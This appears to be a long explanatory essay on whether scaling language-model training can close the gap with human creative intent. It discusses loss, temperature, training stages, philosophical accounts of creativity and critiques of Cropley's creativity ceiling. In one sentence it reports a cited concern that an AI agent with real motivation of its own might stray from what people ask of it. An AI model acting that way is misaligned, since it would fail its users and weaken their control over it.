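# Whether scaling data and compute can close the gap between language models and human creative intent

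## How language models are trained and what scaling means

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text and uses them to generate new text. People now use these models to draft stories, poems, scripts and advertisements. Some researchers and writers hold that the basic training task, predicting the next token (a small piece of text), is a design constraint that will keep models short of what human authors intend and do, however much data and computing power is used. Others expect better prediction to bring the missing abilities with it, or expect later training to supply them. Both positions depend on how the training works, and next-token prediction is only one of several kinds of training that current systems go through.

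### Tokens and loss

Before a model processes a text, a program cuts the text into tokens. Franceschelli and Musolesi, in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, define a token as an item from a finite vocabulary, which may be a word, part of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark. The model then builds up the probability of a whole text from the probability of each token given the ones before it (the upright bar means "given"):

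P(text) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

This factorisation is an identity of probability theory, so it holds for any distribution over whole texts, including the distribution of detective stories whose authors chose the culprit before writing page one. Whether a real network comes close to such a distribution is an empirical question.

The loss measures how well a model predicts text. It is the average, over all tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a story opens "The widow opened the letter and" and continues "ate it." If the model gives "ate" a probability of 0.05, "it" 0.5 and the full stop 0.8, the negative natural logarithms are 3.00, 0.69 and 0.22, and the loss on this continuation is their average, 1.30. If the model had given "ate" 0.10 instead, the loss would have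 been 1.07. During training, an algorithm calculates which small changes to the network's parameters (its adjustable numbers) would have made the actual tokens more probable, applies those changes, and moves on to the next batch of text.

No model can bring the loss down to zero on varied text. In *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) write the loss as a sum of two terms. The first is the entropy of the data, which is fixed and reflects how unpredictable the text is. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of the data. Training can reduce only the second term, so the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If one widow in twenty eats the letter, the ideal forecast for "ate" is 0.05. The loss doesn't measure whether eating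 the letter was a brilliant choice or a mistake.

During this training, the model predicts each token from the human author's preceding words, but when it generates a story, it has to continue from words it produced itself.

### Sampling and temperature

At each step, a trained model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A separate procedure picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Franceschelli and Musolesi note that this procedure can discard some tokens, or sharpen or flatten the probabilities, before picking.

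Temperature is the usual control for sharpening and flattening. The procedure raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. At temperature 1 the model's probabilities stay as they are. Suppose that only four words could follow "The widow opened the letter and":

| Next word | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
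|---|---|---|---|
| read | 83% | 60% | 43% |
| wept | 14% | 25% | 28% |
| laughed | 2% | 10% | 17% |
| ate | 0.6% | 5% | 12% |

At the low temperature setting, the widow reads her letter in five runs out of six. At the high setting, she eats it in about one run out of eight. But temperature never changes the ranking of possible next tokens, and it applies to every token alike, so a high setting makes an improbable preposition more likely just as readily as an improbable idea.

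A second control, nucleus sampling, excludes the least likely tokens. According to AWS's *Request and Response*, the documentation for running Anthropic's Claude models on Amazon's cloud, the method ranks tokens by probability, adds up the probabilities from the top, and drops the remaining tokens once the total reaches a chosen value. With that value at 0.9, the model can still have the widow read, weep or laugh, but not eat the letter.

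In *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024) found that temperature correlated only weakly with novelty in generated stories and moderately with incoherence. Popular accounts still often treat temperature as a control for creativity. *Large Language Models for Cyber Security* (2025), for instance, calls high-temperature responses "more creative, unpredictable, and even a little playful". Some developers have since stopped letting users adjust the setting. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, fixes the temperature of its Kimi K2.6 model, and Anthropic's Claude 5 Sonnet no longer supports the setting, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*.

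### From base model to finished system

Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model is trained to predict the next token in a very large body of text. It starts from random parameters and produces a base model. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a base model is generally not yet suited to practical use. For example, a base model given a request for a poem may continue with three more requests for poems, because lists of requests also occur in its training text. Post-training covers everything engineers do to the parameters after pretraining.

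Most companies publish little about how they train their models, but the Allen Institute for AI released the data, code and intermediate versions for every stage of *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). The team pretrained the larger of its two models, with 32 billion parameters, on 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text. They then trained it on 100 billion tokens of selected material, with a lot of mathematics, code and question answering, and on a similar amount that included many long documents. These three stages took about 47 days, compared with about 9 for the post-training of the first release. The team deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in the selected material to prepare the model for post-training. A present-day base model is therefore trained on text that its makers have already weighted towards the tasks they care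 about, not simply on the internet as it stands.

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on example requests paired with good answers. Huang and colleagues show that fine-tuning minimises the same token-by-token loss as pre-training, now computed on the answer given the request.

Training on human preferences changes that objective from predicting human text to producing answers that a judge, human or artificial, prefers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard procedure, in which the fine-tuned model writes several answers to a request and people rank them. Engineers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those rankings. They then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original fine-tuned model. Direct preference optimisation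 needs less compute because it skips the reward model and trains the language model on pairs of better and worse answers.

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks uses a test instead of a judge. The model attempts a mathematics problem many times, a program compares each result with the known answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Training maximises the expected reward over answers the model itself generates. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the method, reports that engineers who train for this kind of task often skip preference training.

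Huang and colleagues work out what such training aims at when an answer can only pass or fail. Say a model solves a problem by algebra in 20 per cent of attempts, solves it with a diagram in 10 per cent, and fails in the rest. The target is the model's own distribution with the failures removed: algebra two thirds of the time, the diagram one third. An approach that the model never tries gets no reward and stays at zero, a limitation that *What Broke & Why* also stresses. (In practice, random error over many rounds tends to narrow the mix of successful answers as well.)

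The final ingredient is the computation a model spends on each request after training. Reasoning models spend more of it by writing out intermediate steps, often at great length, before they answer. OpenAI lets programmers choose levels of reasoning effort from "none" to "max", although not every model accepts every level. Its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, does not support "none".

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning therefore use the next-token objective, while preference training and reinforcement learning do not. A finished model still produces all its text, including its reasoning, one token at a time, which causes a good deal of confusion. Franceschelli and Musolesi describe even an AI agent's reasoning as predicting what is likely to come next. That correctly describes the procedure, but after heavy reinforcement learning the probabilities are no longer simply estimates of what a human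 writer would put next, because training has moved them towards whatever earned reward.

The stages of training also overlap. The Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained the model described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) with a secondary objective of predicting tokens beyond the next one. It then trained separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding, and trained a single model to match the token probabilities of more than ten of them on text the single model wrote. For tasks that are hard to verify, the model itself graded answers against written criteria. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) mixes the methods further: the model predicts the next segment of an ordinary document and receives a reward based on how its prediction compares with the real segment.

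### What can be scaled

Developers can increase at least five quantities:

- The number of parameters. Olmo 3's larger model has 32 billion; DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, of which 49 billion are active for any one token.
- The amount of training data: 5.5 trillion tokens in Olmo 3's main pretraining run, 33 trillion for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.
- Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. A common rule of thumb for pretraining multiplies active parameters by tokens and by six, which gives roughly 10²⁴ operations for the Olmo model and 10²⁵ for DeepSeek's.
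- Reinforcement-learning compute. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, put it at 3.75 per cent of pretraining compute for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, and report a more than tenfold increase between OpenAI's o1 and o3.
- Compute at the time of use, which pays for longer reasoning or for several attempts at the same request.

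In its older, narrower sense, scaling means increasing parameters, training data and training compute. Its effects are described by scaling laws. As *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) recounts, researchers found in 2020 that loss follows a predictable power law in model size and data. For reinforcement learning, Khatri and colleagues instead fitted the success rate on held-out mathematics problems with an S-shaped curve that levels off at a ceiling, based on experiments that took more than 400,000 processor-hours. The ceiling depended on the training recipe, and computing the network's final step at higher precision was enough to raise it from 0.52 to 0.61. A plateau in one run is therefore weak evidence of a limit on the method.

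More of one quantity does not always make up for less of another. DeepSeek's two V4 base models saw nearly the same number of tokens, but the larger has almost six times as many total parameters. In the company's own tests, the larger model scored 55.2 against 30.1 on short factual questions and 87.5 against 86.9 on reasoning tasks, where both may have been close to the highest level the test can measure. After post-training, the smaller model reached comparable results on reasoning when given a larger thinking budget, but still lagged on knowledge. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates that the best share of a fixed training budget to spend on reinforcement learning rises from about 20 per cent at 50 million parameters to about 28 per cent at 680 million. Those models are tiny by current standards, and the figure for a large one could be quite different.

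People who disagree about whether "scaling" will work often use the word for different items on this list. A sceptic may point to small gains from ever larger pretraining runs, and an optimist may reply with a reasoning model's results in mathematics, and both can be right. The design-constraint argument applies most directly to parameters, data and pretraining compute, because increasing these leaves the next-token objective unchanged. Adding reinforcement-learning compute means training more on a different objective. If that closed the gap with human authors, the optimists would be right about scaling, but the sceptics' claim about next-token prediction could still be true.

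## What creative intent means and which gap is in question

Creative intent is what a maker means a work to do, together with the choices made to that end. People who say that language models fall short of it may mean any of three things. Suppose a human author wrote the sentence about the widow who eats her letter as the opening of a crime story. The widow eats the letter because it proves that she poisoned her husband, which readers will learn only on the last page. The author opens this way because she wants readers to grow fond of a murderer before they know what she did. The author is writing the story because a magazine editor asked for something short, dark and funny.

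The author's wish to make readers fond of a murderer is her own purpose, an aim that the maker itself holds. The link between the letter and the last page is part of the governing plan, a plan of the whole that shapes its parts. If the editor sends the request to a language model instead, the request expresses the user's intention, which is what a person using the model wants made. A page can easily reflect one of these without another. A model could please the editor with a dark, funny page whose ending has nothing to do with the letter, or it could tie the letter and ending together neatly without having any aim of its own for the reader.

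### Creativity in the product

Whether the finished story is creative is a separate question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) distinguishes creative persons, processes and products, and notes that most definitions start from the product. Under what psychologists call the standard definition, a product is creative if it is both new and valuable, where value can mean usefulness or fitness for the task. This excludes both a random string of letters, which has no value, and a photocopy of a good sonnet, which isn't new. In *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, Kim and Runco propose scoring products with a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the two ratings instead of adding them. With equal weights, a random string rated 1 for novelty and 0 for value scores 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.5.

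Philosophers disagree about both halves of the definition, value and novelty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from Alison Hills and Alexander Bird, an elaborate torture device that kills its victims too quickly. They argue that the device is creative even though it is no good even as a torture device. The philosopher Margaret Boden, in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. A twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* would deserve credit for comparing sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve, even though Shakespeare did it first. A model that produced the same line would deserve little, because its training text almost certainly included the play. Researchers can search the published training data of a model such as Olmo 3 for a suspicious line, but for most commercial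 models only the developer can do this.

In *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), Boden also sorts creativity by how the new idea comes about. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Her example is Macbeth's image of sleep as a knitter, which works because sleep mends a worried mind much as a knitter mends a torn sleeve. Exploratory creativity finds something unnoticed within an accepted style. Dickens did this when he called Scrooge "a squeezing, wrenching, grasping, scraping, clutching, covetous old sinner", since English grammar had always allowed such a string of adjectives. Transformational creativity changes or drops one of the rules of the style itself. Schoenberg made atonal music possible by dropping the rule that a piece must begin and end in the same key. Boden admits that there is no sharp boundary between exploration and transformation, since even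 a trivial change of rule permits something that was impossible before.

In 2009 Boden considered combination the hardest of the three kinds of creativity for computers. A program could pair ideas endlessly, but it lacked the cultural knowledge to keep only the apt pairs. Language models have since learned much of that knowledge, so more training text can plausibly reduce this obstacle. Franceschelli and Musolesi instead see the limit in transformation. They think that current AI agents can combine and explore but not transform, because a model of existing human language only ever samples from within it. They concede that nobody has a systematic test for transformation, so their claim rests on how the systems work rather than on a test the systems failed.

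All these judgements concern the work. *Beyond Stochastic Parrots* (Moody, 2025), a student thesis, assesses the producer separately, by its purpose, understanding, judgement and continuous evaluation of what it is doing. By those criteria, the chess program Deep Blue could produce creative games while having almost no agency.

### The intentional fallacy

Long before language models existed, literary critics argued over how far a work's quality depends on its maker's intent. In *The Intentional Fallacy*, Wimsatt and Beardsley (1946) defined intention as "design or plan in the author's mind" and denied that critics should judge a poem by it. They argued that if the poet succeeded, the poem itself shows what he was trying to do, and if he failed, the critic has to look outside the poem, in letters and diaries, for an intention that never took effect in the words.

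Wimsatt and Beardsley discuss some lines by John Donne, who contrasts a moving of the earth, which brings harm and fear, with a greater but harmless trembling of the heavenly spheres. One critic, knowing that Donne followed the new astronomy, took the moving of the earth to mean its orbit around the sun, as Copernicus described. Wimsatt and Beardsley answer with evidence from the poem, in which people reckon afterwards what the movement "did and meant". That fits an earthquake but not an orbit that never stops.

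Ananda Coomaraswamy, who had criticised an earlier article by Wimsatt and Beardsley, held the opposite view. He argued that artistic criticism is about whether the artist achieved his intentions, and that whether the work was worth making is a moral question. Wimsatt and Beardsley reply that, on this view, a skilful murder differs from a skilful poem only morally.

If they are right, a reader can judge a language model's poem without first settling whether anyone meant it. But they still thought that poems come from intentions. The words of a poem, they wrote, "come out of a head, not out of a hat", and they thought that people infer a maker's intention from the fact that the thing works. That inference was safe in 1946, but a poem that works may now come from a language model. High ratings from readers can't settle whether the model had anything like a purpose or a plan, which is the point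 in dispute.

Wimsatt and Beardsley made an exception for practical messages, which succeed only if the recipient correctly infers the intention behind them. A request to a language model is a practical message, even when the request is for a poem. An editor who wanted something short, dark and funny can fairly complain about receiving a tender elegy, even if the elegy is good.

### What would close each gap

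For the user's intention, the gap is the distance between what the person wanted and what the model delivered. In their position paper *Assistance, Not Usurpation*, Gallotta, Liapis and Yannakakis give reasons why this is hard to measure, even though the person is there to ask. Creative work often starts from a vague brief, and its goals emerge along the way. Small changes in the wording of a request can change the output unpredictably, and designers may discover only late that the model interpreted the task differently. A user with no settled aim may also accept whatever arrives and decide that it was what she wanted. A fair test would have people write down what they want before they see any output, and let them revise it openly as they go. The gap would have closed if people who didn't know whether they were working with a model or a human writer got what they wanted as often from the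 model as from the human, with no more rounds of correction.

A story without a governing plan would have parts that don't serve the whole, such as a scene in which a widow eats a letter for no reason the story ever gives. An ending that fits the beginning is some evidence of a plan, but it doesn't show when the plan arose. A writer may discover on page 40 that the widow is the culprit, then go back and add the letter to page one. *Specific curiosity as a cause and consequence of transformational creativity* (2015) cites a study of architects who kept noticing unexpected features in their own sketches and then redefined the design task around them.

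So a plan need not exist before the writing starts, but it does have to shape the parts. An experimenter can ask a model for the same story with a different ending and check whether the opening changes to suit it. If the request specifies the ending, a change in the opening shows that the model can follow a plan, but not that it would have made one itself. A more direct test is to find a representation of the ending inside the network, alter it, and check whether the sentences leading up to the ending also change. The gap would have closed if models formed such plans unprompted and kept to them over works as long as those that human authors write.

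Own purpose is the hardest of these to test, because people disagree about what would count. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2017) observed in *Addressing the “Why?” in Computational Creativity* that creative systems generally cannot explain why they are being creative without referring back to their designer's values and goals. A test could therefore look for an aim that neither the designer nor the user supplied. A system would show such an aim if it returned to a subject nobody had assigned, kept at it across many works, and passed up easier rewards to do so. The test can't require that the aim have no outside causes, because no human author would pass; the crime writer's interest in likeable murderers had outside causes too.

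Franceschelli and Musolesi hold AI agents to a high standard, arguing that they have no motivation of their own, don't go on learning from experience and cannot act intentionally, and that intentionality depends on consciousness. One of their reasons is that an agent cannot refuse to generate a response. This is weak evidence either way, since chat models regularly decline requests but do so because developers trained them to. Helliwell (2025), in *Creativity, Agency, and AI*, argues for a much lower standard. According to Helliwell, philosophers' reasons for requiring agency justify requiring only a minimal kind, in which activity serves an end, and not intentional action. People who agree about everything a model does could therefore still disagree about whether this gap has closed. An AI agent working towards a finished novel might already meet Helliwell's standard, but no behaviour would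 meet Franceschelli and Musolesi's without grounds for thinking the system conscious.

### Hard cases

Suppose that a poet, a language model and a monkey at a typewriter each produce the same fourteen-line poem. Judged as products against earlier poems, the three are equally novel and valuable. But the poet had an aim and probably a plan, while the monkey had neither. Many philosophers would refuse to call the monkey's poem creative, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates why with a captivating arrangement of stones on a beach. Someone who learns that wind and waves put the stones there may still enjoy looking at them, but can't call the arrangement creative if creativity requires an agent.

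Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026) instead hold, in the preprint *Creativity Reconsidered*, that people call a maker creative when they infer an ability to produce new and valuable things repeatedly, and not at random. On their account, intentions are good evidence of that ability but not a necessary part of it. If asked for a second poem, the monkey will almost certainly fail, while the poet and the model probably won't. They also argue that people already call AI creative, citing their finding that the phrase "creative AI" became more common in books and news up to 2022. This is weak evidence because, as they concede, the phrase also turns up in denials, and it can simply name software for creative work. Their argument from repetition is stronger, but it likens the model to the poet only in ability and doesn't show that the model has an aim.

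Ghostwriting raises a different difficulty. Suppose a retired general hires a ghostwriter for a memoir meant to clear his name over a lost battle. The general supplies the purpose and judges whether the book achieves it, while the ghostwriter does most of the planning. A model could do the ghostwriter's job without any purpose of its own. Pearson and colleagues object to tracing the intent behind AI works back to the people involved, because neither prompters nor programmers can foresee the output. But the general couldn't foresee the ghostwriter's sentences either, and the memoir still carries out his aim. Lack of foresight matters more for credit, since the general can hardly claim the prose as his own.

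A jazz pianist can start playing with a purpose, such as quieting a noisy room, but no plan. The philosopher Berys Gaut, as summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that nobody can act creatively by following an exact plan, because creating requires some ignorance of the outcome or the means. The poet A. E. Housman, quoted by Wimsatt and Beardsley, reported that lines and whole stanzas came to him on walks after a pint of beer at lunch. So if researchers found that a model writes without a plan, this alone wouldn't put it below human creators, though it would matter a good deal for a crime story whose first sentence depends on its last page.

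When an artist picks up a piece of driftwood, gives it a title and shows it in a gallery, the artist's intent lies in choosing and showing the wood, which the sea shaped without any intent. Someone who generates 200 poems with a model and publishes the best one is doing something similar. Boden describes image-making programs that vary their own rules at random while a person expresses their purpose by picking which images will breed the next generation. Readers who admire the published poem are therefore judging the model and its editor together, so a study of model writing has to report who chose the samples.

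### Several questions in one

Scaling could close one of these gaps and not another. Larger models might serve users so well that editors stop commissioning crime writers, even if nobody finds evidence of purpose in the models themselves. Closing one gap could even widen another. Franceschelli and Musolesi warn that an agent with real motivation of its own might stray from what people ask of it and stop being a useful tool. Anyone who predicts whether scaling will close "the gap" has to say which one, because the evidence differs for each.

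| In question | Evidence that bears on it | Evidence that leaves it open |
|---|---|---|
| Own purpose | Aims that persist across works and that neither user nor designer supplied, together with an argument about what agency requires | Readers' ratings; a model's statements about its own aims, which may echo those of human authors |
| Governing plan | Openings that change to suit a different ending; internal representations of later events that alter earlier sentences | A well-fitting ending on its own |
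| User's intention | The user's verdict, set against aims written down beforehand; rounds of correction compared with a human writer's | Ratings by readers who never saw the request |
| Product quality | Blind judgements of value; comparison with earlier works, including the training data | The maker's account of what the work was meant to do |

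## The argument that next-token training is a design constraint

Writers rarely set out the design-constraint argument in full, but most versions rely on the same four premises:

1. Next-token training rewards a model for matching the likely continuation of existing text.
2. Creative intent needs a departure from the likely, a plan of the whole, and a purpose.
3. A model does not learn what its objective does not reward, or learns it poorly.
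4. Scaling improves a model's performance on the objective without changing the objective.

If all four hold in their strict form, scaling cannot close the gap.

Suppose a model trains on thousands of crime stories, including the one about the widow. In most of them people read their letters, so the model learns to expect that. The author had the widow eat hers to set up the ending, and because she wanted readers to grow fond of a murderer. The loss scores how well the model predicts each word the author wrote, but it doesn't measure whether the ending works or whether anyone likes the widow. A model ten times larger will predict the words better, but it is still trained on the same loss.

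Premise 4 is true of scaling in the older, narrower sense, but not when reinforcement learning is added. Premise 2 combines requirements that belong to different gaps, so premise 3 has to hold for each requirement separately.

### What "likely" means

Premise 1 is easy to misread. Training rewards a model for giving accurate probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. Gallotta and colleagues instead describe language models as "selecting the most probable continuation of text", and they think this biases models towards whatever is most common in the training data. Suppose that human authors continue "The widow opened the letter and" with "read" 60 per cent of the time, "wept" 25, "laughed" 10 and "ate" 5. A model that gives exactly those probabilities has an average loss of 1.03. A model that puts 97 per cent on "read" and 1 per cent on each of the others has an average loss of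 1.86. Training therefore penalises a model for exaggerating how common the usual choice is. A programmer can still make the model choose "read" every time by setting the sampling procedure to take the top token, but that setting is separate from training.

A creativity researcher makes the same argument for general readers in the newsletter Beautiful Minds. He asked the chatbot Claude for the most creative sentence it could write and got one about a woman who kept her childhood in a jar of fireflies. He then asked for the most creative sentence in human history and got one about the universe writing itself into being, one lonely word at a time, which he thought was worse. Psychologists often score originality on tests by how rare an answer is, and he concludes that "AI just isn't built for rarity".

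Two sentences from one chatbot are weak evidence about next-token training, since the chatbot had been through preference training too. The request may also have contributed to the poor results. People who announce the most creative sentence ever written usually produce something grand about the cosmos, and a good predictor of text will do the same. The researcher partly makes this point when he complains that he got the average of what genius is supposed to sound like.

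How likely a continuation is also depends on what the forecaster knows. Someone who has read only the first six words gives a one in twenty chance that the widow eats the letter. Someone who also knows that she poisoned her husband, that the letter proves it and that a policeman is at the door might give it a one in two chance. So a choice can depart far from the usual story and still be fairly predictable to someone who knows the author and the plan. If a model could work out or invent that kind of background, the objective would no longer pull it towards the ordinary opening.

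### Impossible, inefficient or unlikely

People who say that scaling "cannot" close the gap may mean that no amount of next-token training could produce the missing abilities, a claim that one clear counterexample would refute. They may instead mean that next-token training could produce the abilities but would need much more data or compute than some other method, which experimenters can test by giving both methods the same amount of each. Or they may only be predicting that models built roughly as they are today won't close the gap, which could be right even if no mathematical limit prevents it.

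Gallotta and colleagues come closest to saying that the gap can't be closed. They call the limits "architectural", describe an "insurmountable novelty ceiling", and attribute the sameness of model writing to the models' design rather than their tuning. They add that models learn how words relate to each other but not to lived experience, so their poems and personal narratives lack an individual point of view. Some of the evidence they cite fits badly with an insurmountable ceiling, though. They report that people judged models trained with Creative Preference Optimization, which builds measures of creativity into the training objective, to be more novel, diverse and surprising, though quality often fell somewhat. They also cite work in which ethical instructions in the prompt moved a model away from its predictable patterns. A real limit of next-token training could still be raised by changing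 the objective, but it couldn't be raised by changing the prompt, which leaves the training as it was.

Olatunji and Sheppard (2025), in *Next Token Prediction Is a Dead End for Creativity*, call token prediction "fundamentally misaligned with real creativity". Their example is battle rap, in which two performers trade insults in verse, often improvised, in front of a crowd. They argue that predictive models favour surface coherence over spontaneity, originality and improvisational risk, and so cannot truly engage in an adversarial or emotionally resonant exchange. They see creativity as a process between participants rather than an output. Because this objection is about what kind of activity creativity is, scaling up the model wouldn't resolve it.

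It is hard to say what would answer this claim. A chat model already takes the opponent's last verse into account when replying, so responsiveness alone can't be what is missing. The rapper can lose face in front of the crowd and the model can't, but that difference concerns the maker's stakes and belongs with the point about the maker having its own purpose. The word "truly" also makes the claim hard to test, because a sceptic can accept any reply and still deny that the model truly engaged.

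*Battle Rap as a Framework for Human-Machine Co-Creativity*, by Ọlátúnjí, Sheppard and colleagues, presents a system more modest than the paper's title suggests. A human rapper writes the verses, and an AI system judges them for rhyme complexity, coherence and style, while fine-tuned language models imitate various rap styles. Gallotta and colleagues would object to using AI as the judge, because they hold that language models can't reliably judge creative merit and that people must keep the final say. Both groups agree that next-token prediction falls short in creative work, but they disagree about whether it falls short in writing or in judging.

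*Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) makes an equally strong claim about mathematics. It argues that more search covers one type of candidate more thoroughly but never adds a new type, so the shortfall is one of kind, not degree. It therefore rejects the view that recombining known ideas has no fundamental limit and is "only under-scaled". The claim is broader than the design-constraint argument because it also covers search and training on a system's own successful proofs, neither of which is next-token prediction on human text. The paper says that a case in which scaled-up search alone produced a new basic concept would refute this claim. The author knows of no such case but presents the claim as a bet that could lose, not as a matter of principle.

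Franceschelli and Musolesi raise a narrower doubt, which covers only transformational creativity. They concede that an agent can write new tools for itself, which in theory could let it transform the space it works in. They doubt that it will in practice, because a language model writes the tools too. They also observe that the most creative outputs so far come from careful prompting, and that results become generic without a specific prompt. If so, some of the creative intent in a good result belongs to the person who wrote the prompt.

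### Two results against impossibility

*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) criticizes next-token training but acknowledges that producing text one token at a time doesn't by itself rule out any distribution over texts. The paper attributes the problem to teacher forcing, the practice of training a model to predict each token from the human author's preceding words. The researchers found that a model trained this way failed to learn a good predictor in a simple task, and they wonder whether training on thousands of novels could teach a model to write plot twists.

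Wang, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Be as Creative as Humans?*, come closest to a formal argument for the opposite side. They begin with a thought experiment in which an AI makes an artwork that lies undiscovered for twenty years, and then a human artist independently makes an identical one and wins recognition for it. They think the AI's earlier work must count as creative too. They then ask whether a model can match a given group of human creators, rather than defining creativity outright. The model receives partial information about a creator, such as background and training but not the works, and produces its own works. If an evaluator can't tell these from what that creator would have made, the model counts as equally creative.

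The result covers a whole population of creators, tested on a sample. Let E₀ be the share of sampled creators for whom the model fails the evaluator's test, and let δ be the highest failure rate that the researchers will tolerate in the population. If E₀ is below δ, the sample has to contain at least

n ≥ ln(1/t) / (2(δ − E₀)²)

creators for the conclusion to hold with probability 1 − t. If the model fails for 10 per cent of the sample and the researchers will tolerate 20 per cent, then 150 creators are enough for 95 per cent confidence.

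For language models, Wang and colleagues replace the evaluator with a measure built from the next-token loss. They take the model's loss on a creator's actual words, given the information about that creator, and divide it by a quantity that grows with how unpredictable the creator's work is, so the model isn't penalized just because a poet is erratic. On this account, models should be improved on the same objective that sceptics call a constraint.

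The conclusion depends on a large assumption, that the model can properly fit the creators' data. Anyone who accepts premise 3 will reply that next-token training fails to do exactly this. Wang and colleagues also require the model to learn from works together with the conditions and processes that led to them. For the crime story, that would mean training on the editor's commission, the author's notes and the abandoned drafts as well as the published pages. Ordinary collections of text contain little of this material. If Wang and colleagues are right, adding more finished stories may help less than optimists hope, but the problem would be missing data, and the next-token objective could stay as it is.

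Their test also doesn't measure whether a writer has a purpose of its own. A model whose stories were indistinguishable from a person's would count as equally creative whether or not it wanted anything from its readers. In the thought experiment, someone who accepts premise 2 can reply that only the human artist meant something by her picture.

### The case from efficiency

In *The Creative Limits of Next-token Prediction*, an invited talk at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, Raghunathan called it a "convenient illusion" that scaling next-token prediction and adjusting temperature will naturally unlock diverse, open-ended generation. She described the standard method as fundamentally myopic. Most of her case consists of methods that work better, rather than arguments that such generation is impossible. Training on several tokens at once does better on small tasks that need planning.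 Adding random noise to the model's input produces variety at least as well as a high temperature does, with less damage to coherence.

Her last example concerns mathematical reasoning, where repeated attempts at the same problem tend to repeat the same errors. A short prefix telling the model which approach to take made the attempts four times as efficient. Taken at face value, this means the ordinary method needs about four times as much computation to do equally well. That is a good reason to change the method, but it also suggests that scaling the old one would eventually produce the same results, at least on problems of that kind.

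The talk draws on experiments in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, where Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared training methods on puzzles they call a loose abstraction of open-ended work. Controlled puzzles can show that models learn a far-sighted step more readily under one kind of training than another. It is harder to infer from them how much the difference matters for a large model trained on trillions of tokens of real prose.

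Other sources only make forecasts. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun: "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." He was talking about intelligence in general, and the same article finds little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working. The *Beautiful Minds* researcher says that models can't produce radically new ideas "yet", so he is describing current models, not every possible one.

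### Cropley's ceiling

David Cropley, a professor of engineering innovation at the University of South Australia, has put a number on the limit. His article appeared in the *Journal of Creative Behaviour* in November 2025 with a title taken from the unfinished sentence "The cat sat on the …?" Dolan (2025), in *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur-level creativity*, explains the reasoning. Cropley starts from the standard definition of creativity and multiplies its two parts:

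C = E × N

E is effectiveness, N is novelty, and each runs from 0 to 1. For a language model, Cropley links effectiveness to probability. "Mat" is a highly probable ending to the sentence about the cat, so it is effective but expected. "Red wrench" is improbable, so it is novel but makes no sense. He therefore treats novelty as whatever effectiveness leaves over, N = 1 − E, which gives

C = E(1 − E)

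This product is 0.09 when E is 0.1, rises to 0.25 when E is 0.5, and falls back to 0.09 when E is 0.9. So no output can score above 0.25. On a scale of human creativity that runs from personal insight to legendary work, Cropley places this maximum at the boundary between the everyday amateur and the professional. To support this, he cites studies in which AI-written stories and solutions ranked between the 40th and 50th percentile of human work.

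The algebra is correct, but the number depends on the assumption that novelty falls in a straight line as effectiveness rises. Cropley's reasoning about the cat supports only the weaker claim that one falls as the other rises, and many curves do that. Each row of this table has full novelty at zero effectiveness and no novelty at full effectiveness:

| Assumed relation | Effectiveness at the peak | Highest possible score |
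|---|---|---|
| N = (1 − E)² | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| N = 1 − E (Cropley) | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| N = 1 − E² | 0.58 | 0.385 |
| N = 1 − E⁴ | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| N = 1 − E¹⁰ | 0.79 | 0.72 |

With N = 1 − E², for example, the score is E − E³, which peaks where 3E² = 1. Depending on the curve, the ceiling can lie almost anywhere between 0 and 1. Without a reason to prefer the straight line, we can't infer anything from where the ceiling falls on a scale of human achievement. Dolan lists the linear relation among the study's limits, as a simplification of ideas from information theory. The usual measure of surprise in information theory, the negative logarithm of the probability, makes the problem worse because the ceiling then also depends on the base of the logarithm. It is 0.37 with natural logarithms and 0.53 with logarithms to base 2.

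Cropley's strict maximum requires every output to lie exactly on the trade-off line. A looser trade-off may set no useful ceiling. On average, unusual ideas fail more often than usual ones, for people as well as for models, but good writers rely on the unusual ideas that succeed.

His formula also gives odd results for the widow example. Using the probabilities above, "read" scores 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, "wept" 0.19, "laughed" 0.09 and "ate" 0.05. The dullest continuation, "read", gets nearly the highest possible creativity score, while "ate", which makes the story work, gets the lowest of the four. A misprint with a probability of 0.05 would score the same as "ate". Probability measures how often writers continue in a certain way, but effectiveness depends on what the continuation does for the story.

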